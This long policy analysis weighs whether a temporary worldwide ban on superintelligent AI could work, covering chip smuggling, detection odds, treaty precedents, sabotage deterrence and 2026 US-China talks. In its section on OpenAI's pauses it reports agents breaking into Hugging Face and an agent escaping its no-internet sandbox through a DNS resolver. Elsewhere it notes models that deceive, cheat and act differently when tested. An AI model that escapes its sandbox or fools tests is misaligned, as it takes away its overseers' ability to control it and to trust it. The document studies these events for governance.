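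If the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s, even the lowest estimate would be enough to exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days. The median estimate would be enough for a run a hundred times that limit in about three weeks. Controls that let this many chips through could not enforce a ban.

The export controls that smugglers evaded were weak, though. The US agency responsible had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, sellers mostly lost track of chips after delivery, and the Chinese government had no duty to help enforce the controls. A treaty that included China would put inspectors at both ends of the smuggling route. The smuggled chips also went to many buyers, and nobody has shown that one project could have gathered them all in secret.

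A customer can also rent chips in a third country instead of smuggling them, a workaround that the UN board warned about. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau said its new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, would stop customers from using rented computing to get round the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), overseas data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the department named because of the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on. The rule exempts many American-owned customers.

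Large data centres are harder to hide than the chips inside them. Epoch AI, a small research group, keeps a public database of large AI data centres, compiled from public information such as satellite images and building permits. In late 2025 it estimated that the database covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chip companies had delivered. Intelligence agencies could probably find more, since they also have spies and better imagery.

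A government could build a datacenter underground, though the heat would still have to leave the ground somewhere. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider this as a defence against missiles, and estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. But these figures are for a site on the scale of the world's largest, and a bunker for a thousand chips would be a much more ordinary project.

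#### How long a secret might last

If the chance of detecting a project is p in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it stays hidden for n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At a 30% yearly chance of detection, a project has a 0.7³, or about 34%, chance of staying hidden for three years. Those are poor odds for a government that would face sanctions or worse, but they also mean a ban would fail to catch a determined cheat about a third of the time. With five such projects in different countries, the chance that at least one stays hidden for three years is 1 − 0.66⁵, or about 88%. Most of the five might achieve nothing, even if they stay hidden.

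The 30% is only an illustration. Past secret programmes give a rough idea of what the real figure might be, although the dates are approximate and intelligence agencies suspected some of the programmes earlier:

| Programme | Hidden for | How it came to light | Chance of lasting that long at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1975 | 14 years | A scientist defected | 0.7% |
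| Iraqi uranium enrichment, from 1982 | 9 years | Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors | 4% |
| Syrian nuclear reactor, from 2001 | 6 years | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs | 12% |
| Illegal production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, from 2012 | 6 years | Scientists measured it in the air | 12% |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz, from 2000 | 2 years | An exile group announced it | 49% |

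Together these make five discoveries in 37 years of secrecy, a discovery rate of about 13.5% a year. At that rate, a project has a 65% chance of staying hidden for three years. The true rate was probably lower, because the list cannot include programmes that nobody discovered. But none of these governments faced a treaty with resident inspectors, a register of key equipment and rewards for informants. If four sources of information each gave a 10% chance of detection a year and were independent, together they would give a 34% chance.

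The yearly chance of detection also matters less for short projects. Someone who already has a thousand working chips needs about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, and if the chance of detection is 30% a year, they have a 97% chance of finishing unnoticed. Detection therefore depends on the long stages before the run, when the project buys chips, fits out a building and recruits staff. It also depends on the project needing many runs, as an attempt at superintelligence almost certainly would.

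### What made earlier treaties easy or hard to evade

People most often compare a ban on superintelligent AI to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Enriching uranium takes rare equipment and large plants, and inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium on a cloth wiped across a wall. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared facilities twice a year. North Korea joined the treaty, withdrew in 2003, and tested a bomb three years later. After failing to detect Iraq's programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places, including undeclared ones.

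Supporters of a ban like to compare AI chips to uranium enrichment equipment because both are hard to make, but the comparison gets weaker over time. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a forbidden training run needs, whereas physics roughly fixes how much enriched uranium a bomb needs. Reactor fuel also has to be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, while the chips that run a chatbot could be training a forbidden model the same day. And the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, an exemption that would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence.

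The Biological Weapons Convention shows what happens without verification. It came into force in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union had helped write it but secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on bad meat. Outsiders learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

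This precedent gives reason to doubt that informants would expose a covert AI project, because a closed state kept a very large workforce quiet for more than a decade. A biological weapons program is easier to hide than large-scale computation, since its laboratories look much like vaccine plants and need little electricity. Research into better algorithms is also easier to hide than a training run, since a few dozen people in an office block might do it on equipment that any university would own.

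Inspectors have done much better under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The convention has worked less well against undeclared stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes, but investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the draft AI agreement's challenge inspections are modeled on this right. But no member used it in the convention's first 25 years, so it does little to deter cheating. Governments apparently feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or a demand in return.

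A chemical inspector can take a sample and identify the molecules in it, but once someone has cleared a chip's memory, nobody can tell by examining it whether it trained a forbidden model last month. AI inspectors therefore need records made while the chip is running, which the commitments and the network devices are meant to provide.

The most successful of these treaties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Countries in the treaty may not trade those chemicals with countries outside it, which made refusing to join costly, and richer members paid poorer ones to convert their factories. When emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012, monitoring stations detected the gas in the air, and researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern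 China. Chinese authorities acted against the producers, and emissions soon fell.

Unlike CFCs, computation leaves nothing in the atmosphere for other countries to measure. CFC manufacturers also had affordable substitutes, so they lost little by complying with the Montreal Protocol. Whether superintelligence has a substitute is debatable. Supporters of a ban say that less general AI could supply most of the benefits, such as new medicines, but a government that wants a decisive military advantage would not accept that as a substitute. The protocol's economic incentives would suit an AI agreement better than its monitoring would. Members could share chips and AI services with one another and refuse them to everyone else.

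### From sanctions to sabotage and force

Leahy and Alfour would punish violations with export controls, tariffs, sanctions and trade embargoes. They also want governments to recognise a right of self-defence against any country that pursues superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares are more explicit. They accept in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, that signatories might have to use military force, or even fight a war if the other side escalated. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

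Economic penalties would work best against small and medium-sized countries, which cannot make their own AI chips and depend on trade with the treaty's members. They would work far less well against the United States or China. The Security Council could not authorise measures against either, because both have a veto.

Force has had mixed results against weapons programmes. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor built another. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor went less well, since Iraq responded by starting a secret enrichment programme that inspectors missed for nine years. After the June 2025 strike, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its most highly enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre could have the same effect. It would destroy chips, but the model's weights might already be elsewhere,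 and the owner would have a strong reason to build the next site in secret.

A military strike would also be hard to justify legally. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. A state that had never joined the treaty would not have violated it either. Many governments would see a strike on that state as aggression, whatever the attackers believed about the danger.

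#### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter every state from trying to build superintelligence, so that no treaty is needed. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten every other state, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate the others. The other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished.

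The scheme's measures escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because training runs are delicate and their results are unpredictable even without interference.

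"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states already deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, because each can sabotage the others' projects. It says that large data centres are easy to find and impossible to defend against hypersonic missiles, and that every company leaks information. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that states agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection so that nobody attacks one that only serves ordinary customers.

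MAIM's clear advantage over a treaty is that it could restrain states that refuse to sign one. But it differs from nuclear deterrence in ways that make war more likely. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas a state following MAIM would attack first, based on a judgement about what a rival's computers will soon be able to do. That judgement is uncertain, and if AI research accelerates, leaders might have only weeks to make it, which would tempt them to strike early. Covert sabotage is attractive because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary bug, but it can't deter anyone if nobody notices it.

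The main danger of attacking data centres is that the most likely targets belong to nuclear powers. If each physical attack carried a 5% risk of major war, ten attacks would carry a risk of about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Cyber sabotage would presumably be safer each time, though a state might use it far more often. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the risk of war is acceptable if the alternative is extinction. That follows from their premise, but governments that think extinction unlikely will not accept that risk. The disagreement over force is therefore mostly about how dangerous superintelligence is.

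### Would rivals simply continue?

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. Without verification, they write, each side would fear the other's secret work and "would simply continue". Anthropic's Amodei has predicted that authoritarian countries would also continue. By contrast, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* adds that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders do not want to die.

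These claims sound like opposites, but a simple model shows how both could be right. Two rival states each decide whether to build a superintelligence. Sole control of one is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and losing control of it costs both of them 20. The risk of losing control is 10% if one state builds, and 12% if both race and therefore take less care. If both build and keep control, each has an even chance of winning. One state's expected results are then:

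| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −2.9 |
| Build | −1.1 | −2.4 |

For instance, building alone is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. Each state's best choice is to hold back if its rival holds back and to build if its rival builds. Neither state wants the race, yet each will enter it if it expects the other to. Verification can change the outcome by giving each state a reason to believe that the other has stopped.

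At a 2% risk of losing control, building alone is worth 0.98 − 0.4 = 0.58, so a state gains by building even if it is certain its rival has stopped. Verification alone would not help then, and the treaty would need penalties. In this model, a state gains by building alone only if the risk is below about 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They believe the real risk is close to 100%, in which case building is pointless whatever the rival does, and the urgent task is to stop the rival.

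The numbers are invented, and real leaders disagree about the risk even within one government. The model may also understate how much leaders fear defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Still, the model shows that evidence about the risk and about rivals could change a government's mind, though a government that doubts both will probably continue.

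### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

In September 2026, after several heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry for its view. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, first replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). His tone may have been a reaction to Amodei, who had just argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Guo gave a fuller answer a day later. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as calling for prompt safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it, but he did not endorse a slowdown or a ban.

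Later that month President Xi visited the White House, and the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The American announcement calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the talks concern AI in general, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one says "AI" throughout. Neither statement mentions a prohibition.

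The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aims of the US-China dialogue on AI in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings. It also reports that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

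Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He called this one of the trip's major achievements. The promise is among the hardest to check, since Harack and colleagues expected that rules on AI weapons would be only partly verifiable even after five years of work.

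Competition continued, and the American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best that Chinese companies could buy with a licence. He said they were ordering few of them while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. He also called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

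These chip restrictions could make a ban easier to enforce in some ways and harder in others. They limit what a Chinese covert project could use today, and they give American officials practice in tracing chips. But they also encourage China to make its own chips, in factories that American export rules do not reach. If the two countries ever negotiate a limit on training, the United States will know least about the chips made in China.

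Neither government announced anything in 2026 that would let it check the other's training runs. The incident channel comes closest, but it relies on each side to report its own accidents. Still, a government that receives a report learns something about its rival's systems that it would otherwise need spies to learn, and the officials who run the channel will know whom to call. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

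## What would make a temporary ban realistic

A permanent worldwide ban that no one can evade is not feasible as long as the United States and China cannot check each other's training runs. A temporary ban is easier to maintain because it only has to last until the delay has done some good. It might hold for three years even if it would almost certainly fail within thirty.

### Four meanings of "feasible"

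A ban is technically enforceable if the authorities could find and stop most violations. It is politically attainable if enough governments would adopt it, and durable if it would stay in force and keep working for as long as people need it. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how the harm it prevents compares with the benefits people give up.

A proposal can pass one of these tests and fail another. An AI company can enforce a pause on itself in minutes by turning off its chips, but its rivals don't have to follow. Scher and colleagues think their draft agreement would work technically but admit that the political will for it is missing. President Biden's reporting rule for the largest training runs was attainable and put little burden on companies, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

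Anthropic's chief executive conflated two of these meanings in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. The second and third are about whether a pause would do more good than harm. The first is a good reason for democracies not to pause alone, but it doesn't show that a joint pause with China is impossible.

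Progress on one condition for a realistic ban can help with another. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that better verification would make a halt less burdensome, because governments could let more kinds of AI work continue. A less burdensome ban should also be easier to pass and to keep in place.

### How long an imperfect ban might hold

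Suppose there is a 2% chance in the first year that someone evades the ban and builds a superintelligence. As algorithms improve and violators learn, the chance rises by two points a year, to 4% in the second year and 6% in the third. The chance that the ban is still holding after *n* years is then

(1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.04) × … × (1 − 0.02*n*)

The chance that the ban lasts two years is 0.98 × 0.96, or about 94%. The chance that it has failed rises from 6% after two years to 27% after five and 69% after ten. On average, the ban would last about seven and a half years.

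| Yearly chance of successful evasion | Failed within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 2%, rises two points a year | 6% | 27% | 69% |
| The same, but inspectors stop half of the projects that would have succeeded | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| Starts at 2%, rises four points a year | 8% | 42% | 90% |
| Starts at 2%, doubles every year | 6% | 51% | 100% |
| Stays at 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% |

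The numbers are invented, and the model is crude. It counts only evasions that end in a superintelligence, so it excludes a developer who trains a modest but forbidden AI and gets caught. It assumes the chance of evasion rises smoothly, though a discovery on the scale of the transformer could suddenly multiply it and a well-placed informant could reduce it. It also assumes both the United States and China take part. If either stayed out, the first year's figure would be far above 2%.

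Early detection helps in every year, so halving the yearly chance has a large effect over ten years. Faster AI progress has the opposite effect. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed the point that its own safety policy defines as dramatic acceleration due to AI. Research probably would not keep compounding like that during a ban, because a ban would stop the large training runs that produce each better AI research assistant, though people could still use the existing ones. If it did, the row that doubles every year would be the best guide.

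The assumptions matter much less for a short ban. Across the table, the chance of failure ranges from 3% to 8% within two years, but from 18% to near certainty within ten. Someone who doesn't know which row is right can still be fairly confident that a two-year ban would hold if the major powers have joined it.

#### How much delay is enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would be useful, provided that developers spend it on alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study these behaviors directly.

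Yudkowsky and Soares want a much longer ban. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they expect that a halt may have to last for decades, until biotechnology has produced people clever enough to get superintelligence right on the first attempt. If that means genetic changes made before birth, the researchers would need about twenty-five years to grow up and train. In the main version of the model, a ban has less than a 1% chance of lasting even twenty years. If enforcers could hold the yearly chance of the ban failing at 2%, it would have a 60% chance of lasting twenty-five years. The plan therefore depends on stopping evasion from getting easier, which would take repeated cuts to the compute limit and lasting restrictions on research. Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that more efficient methods or a rogue actor would probably defeat any ban eventually.

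A longer ban isn't always safer. Suppose a superintelligence built today would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each year of safety research would cut that chance by a fifth. One built in secret would have a 60% chance whenever it was finished, because secret developers take less care and get less outside help. If someone builds a superintelligence as soon as the ban ends, the total risk is 40% with no ban, 28% with a two-year ban, 25% with a four-year ban and 43% with a ten-year ban. The ten-year ban is riskier than no ban because a secret project would usually finish before the ban ended.

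This is the best version of the complaint that a ban would drive research underground. It depends on secret builders being more dangerous than today's companies. If they were only equally dangerous, the ten-year ban would bring the risk down to 29%. Yudkowsky and Soares would replace the 40% with a figure close to 100%, since they think nearly any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. They would also expect a few years of ordinary safety research to barely change that figure, so in their view the longest ban that can hold is the best one.

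### Who decides when the ban ends

The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would judge whether its two conditions, public buy-in and a "broad scientific consensus" on safety, have been met. A legislative vote or a referendum could establish public buy-in, but scientific consensus is harder to certify. The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that want to build them, and many of the ban's keenest supporters might never agree that any superintelligence was safe.

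A law could deal with part of this problem by naming the judges in advance. National academies could choose a panel, with a limit on members who have a financial stake, and the law could require, say, three-quarters of the panel to agree. The panel would still have to give an opinion on a system that nobody had built, but that opinion would be more credible if the law specified what evidence to look for.

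OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety documentation as one kind of evidence. Developers would have to produce it before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those aviation and nuclear engineers prepare. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that such arguments are hard to complete because new abilities keep emerging as models improve.

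A later OpenAI proposal would set a series of limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but the company did not specify the threshold or what would count as passing. An inspector could at least examine evidence about monitoring, which isn't possible with a consensus. The inspector should not work for the developer and would have to allow for models that behave better when they detect a test.

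#### If the conditions are never met

If nobody can meet the conditions for lifting a temporary ban, the ban is permanent, even though no legislature voted for a permanent one. Supporters can reply that nobody should build superintelligence if nobody can show that it is safe. That position is consistent, but it makes the ban less durable, because companies and governments that expect the ban never to end have more reason to cheat or withdraw.

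Lawmakers could instead require a fresh vote every few years. They would then have to decide whether the ban lapses or continues if the vote fails or never takes place. A ban that continues may remain in force after the reasons for it are gone, but if it lapses, every developer knows the date when a race might begin and can prepare for it. Lapsing is the worse mistake for an international ban, because a government that suspects its rival of preparing for that date will prepare too. The treaty could therefore continue by default and require the panel to report at each review which evidence is still missing.

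Conditions can also be too easy. The pause in the US bill, for example, could end without any progress on alignment.

### What builds up during a pause

If a pause covers only training, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep having ideas. When the pause ends, developers could use all the accumulated chips and ideas in one very large training run. AI policy writers call this an overhang.

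Suppose a ban lasts five years, during which the world's AI computing power doubles every year and algorithmic efficiency grows 1.9-fold a year, Forethought's estimate for small training runs of a fixed size. Developers would then have 32 times as much computing power and methods about 25 times as efficient, so their first training run after the ban could use about 800 times as much effective computing power as the last one before it.

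Before the ban, training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency perhaps 2.8-fold, or nearly 13-fold combined. The jump would therefore equal a little over two and a half years of ordinary progress, made all at once. The world would still have gained time, since five years had passed, but developers would have skipped the intermediate models on which safety researchers would have tested their methods.

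One reply is to limit chips as well as training. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from before President Xi's visit to Washington, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It argues that recursive self-improvement needs huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it significantly. If the cap held the stock of chips constant, only the 25-fold gain in efficiency would remain.

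The other reply is to end the ban in steps. A regulator could triple the legal limit every six months and test the resulting models before each increase. Closing an 800-fold gap would take about six steps, or three years, and closing a 25-fold gap would take about three steps. Companies with idle chips would lobby to go faster, so legislators should put the schedule in the original law, before anyone knows who would gain from changing it.

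Ideas are harder to restrict than chips, but not everything that accumulates during a ban is harmful. Five years without larger models would also give people time to improve alignment methods and verification hardware. A ban that funds this work is more likely to end safely than one that only forbids development.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, which gives a little evidence of how pauses begin and end. The first pause began in late July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and lasted two weeks. It was the first time the company had halted any development over safety, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

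OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a second trigger for the pause. An unreleased model called Astra had shown early signs of reaching the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety policy. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. Smaller runs and product work continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

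The new safeguards failed about a month later. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a DNS resolver, a service that turns website names into network addresses, to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI then stopped running its most capable models altogether. The company said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system with further simulated attacks. It resumed on 1 October, after eleven days, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company also said that a central system could now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

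These episodes show that a willing owner can stop frontier training quickly. They are weak evidence about enforcement, because nobody was trying to hide a run from OpenAI. The two pauses also lasted only 25 days in total, so they are a poor guide to whether a company would accept a two-year pause.

OpenAI's two pauses are more informative about end conditions. The company chose conditions that an engineer could check, such as closing a particular gap, and they were clear enough for both pauses to end. But OpenAI also judged whether it had met its own conditions, and the first time it resumed too early. An outside judge with no product to launch might have looked for longer, although a different inspector might not have thought of the DNS resolver either.

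Commercial pressure was strong throughout. By 11 September OpenAI had launched Astra and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies with staff that week, but that agreement might be hard to reach. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. In February 2026 it weakened that promise, citing the problem of one developer pausing alone (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Governments have a reason to make a pause compulsory when companies want to pause but fear losing ground.

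### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposes slowing down instead of a ban, and stressed that this "does not mean halting model training". In his September essay, he wrote that he changed course because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with China.

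The November essay outlines a law based on the plan that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. In the summary by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, developers would have to assess risks when a frontier model starts training or goes into internal use. Government or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and capability thresholds would stop models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

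A rule that forbids a company to train a model until it is safe enough is a temporary ban on that model, even if it isn't called one. Amodei and supporters of a ban therefore disagree partly about whether development should continue until testers find a problem, as he prefers, or stop until someone shows that there isn't one.

The waiting period, the newest part, would last 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial", which is true for an industry where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

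Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of 14 days per model generation absurdly small. He calculates that if a system that nobody can stop is six generations away, the offer adds up to 84 days. The same calculation for the proposed law gives 360 to 540 days, which roughly matches the lower half of Amodei's extra year or two.

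Even these figures overstate the delay, because staff can keep using the previous model while they wait. If a new model makes research 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor did, the speed-up in METR's small pilot experiment, a 14-day wait delays progress by only about six days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days each would delay it by five to eight months in total. The pilot covered only one task, so the real figure could be quite different, but a waiting period of this length looks too short to provide the time Amodei says is needed. An agency would have to use its power to extend the wait.

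#### Critics who want more and critics who want less

Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the sensible thing is to stop the car. He thinks Anthropic should stop, alone if necessary, and tell the world why. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer waiting period without a guarantee that competitors will too. Amodei might reply that a company that drops out loses its influence over the others, since he believes responsible practices spread when a leading company adopts them.

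Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this influence justifies staying at the front, because doing so pushes Anthropic's rivals to move faster as well as to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own practices badly inadequate. Mowshowitz and Anthropic agree that a federal law should leave states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued. When a draft of Anthropic's preferred federal bill leaked in October, some safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

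Others think the proposals go too far. The investor David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Amodei's reply that the rules he has favoured often exempt smaller companies or less capable models. This is a better answer to the charge that he wants to shut out competitors than to the charge of bureaucracy. Parekh notes that the heads of several rival companies backed the September plan within hours, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not.

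Some researchers see no emergency. When Anthropic warned in June that AI might soon improve itself, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complained of a "hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which makes this view harder to defend but does not prove that the acceleration will continue.

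### What a pause would cost

A ban would do the most harm to people who die waiting for something AI could have invented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by five years would result in 30 million more deaths.

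That is an enormous loss, but human extinction would kill more than eight billion people. By this count, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. People who think the total risk is lower than that will reject the ban, and people who take the surveys of AI researchers seriously will probably accept it. The calculation also overstates the harm of delay, because it assumes that every cure requires superintelligence.

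Yudkowsky and Soares would keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and would allow medical AI under supervision as long as it didn't become too general. They think the United States over-regulates housing, nuclear power and new drugs, and suggest that governments worried about slow progress should loosen those rules instead. Exceptions for medicine would preserve many of AI's benefits, but a covert project could pose as medical work, so inspectors would need to check that medical models were limited to medicine.

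Investors would lose money too. Continuations expects a slowdown to make the stock market fall, but argues that the fall would be milder now than after companies have borrowed more. It also argues that a joint slowdown would benefit every AI company, because customers are years behind in using what existing models can do. OpenAI's shortage of computing power for Astra is some evidence against this, since customers are clearly willing to pay for better models even if they are slow to reorganise their work around AI.

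### Political prospects after the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any bill will still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Trump has called fears about AI a hoax and opposes global control of it. His term runs until January 2029, so a federal ban before then is unlikely unless he changes his mind.

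A Democratic majority would not guarantee a ban either, because many of the party's members may prefer milder rules. Those rules could still help make a temporary ban possible. The White House has backed an accord that, Amodei writes, recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In August, lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. If Congress adopts these measures along with the checks on exported chips, the United States will have inspectors inside AI companies, a legal power to halt a training run, and some record of where its chips go, all of which a temporary ban would need.

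States could act sooner. If the federal law is only a minimum, as Amodei and Mowshowitz want, California could set stricter limits for the leading companies based there.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government opposes Sobel's bill but is considering narrower measures against risks to national security. A British ban would stop few frontier training runs in any case. Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 may help the campaign more, because the government could raise the subject with the US and China together.

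Another serious incident could change these prospects quickly. OpenAI's two pauses and Amodei's call for a slowdown each followed one. The standfirst of *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti is right that the next incident may be too severe to learn from. But governments that are unwilling to ban anything yet can train inspectors, register chips and agree on the conditions for ending a ban, so that a ban adopted in an emergency could start within days.
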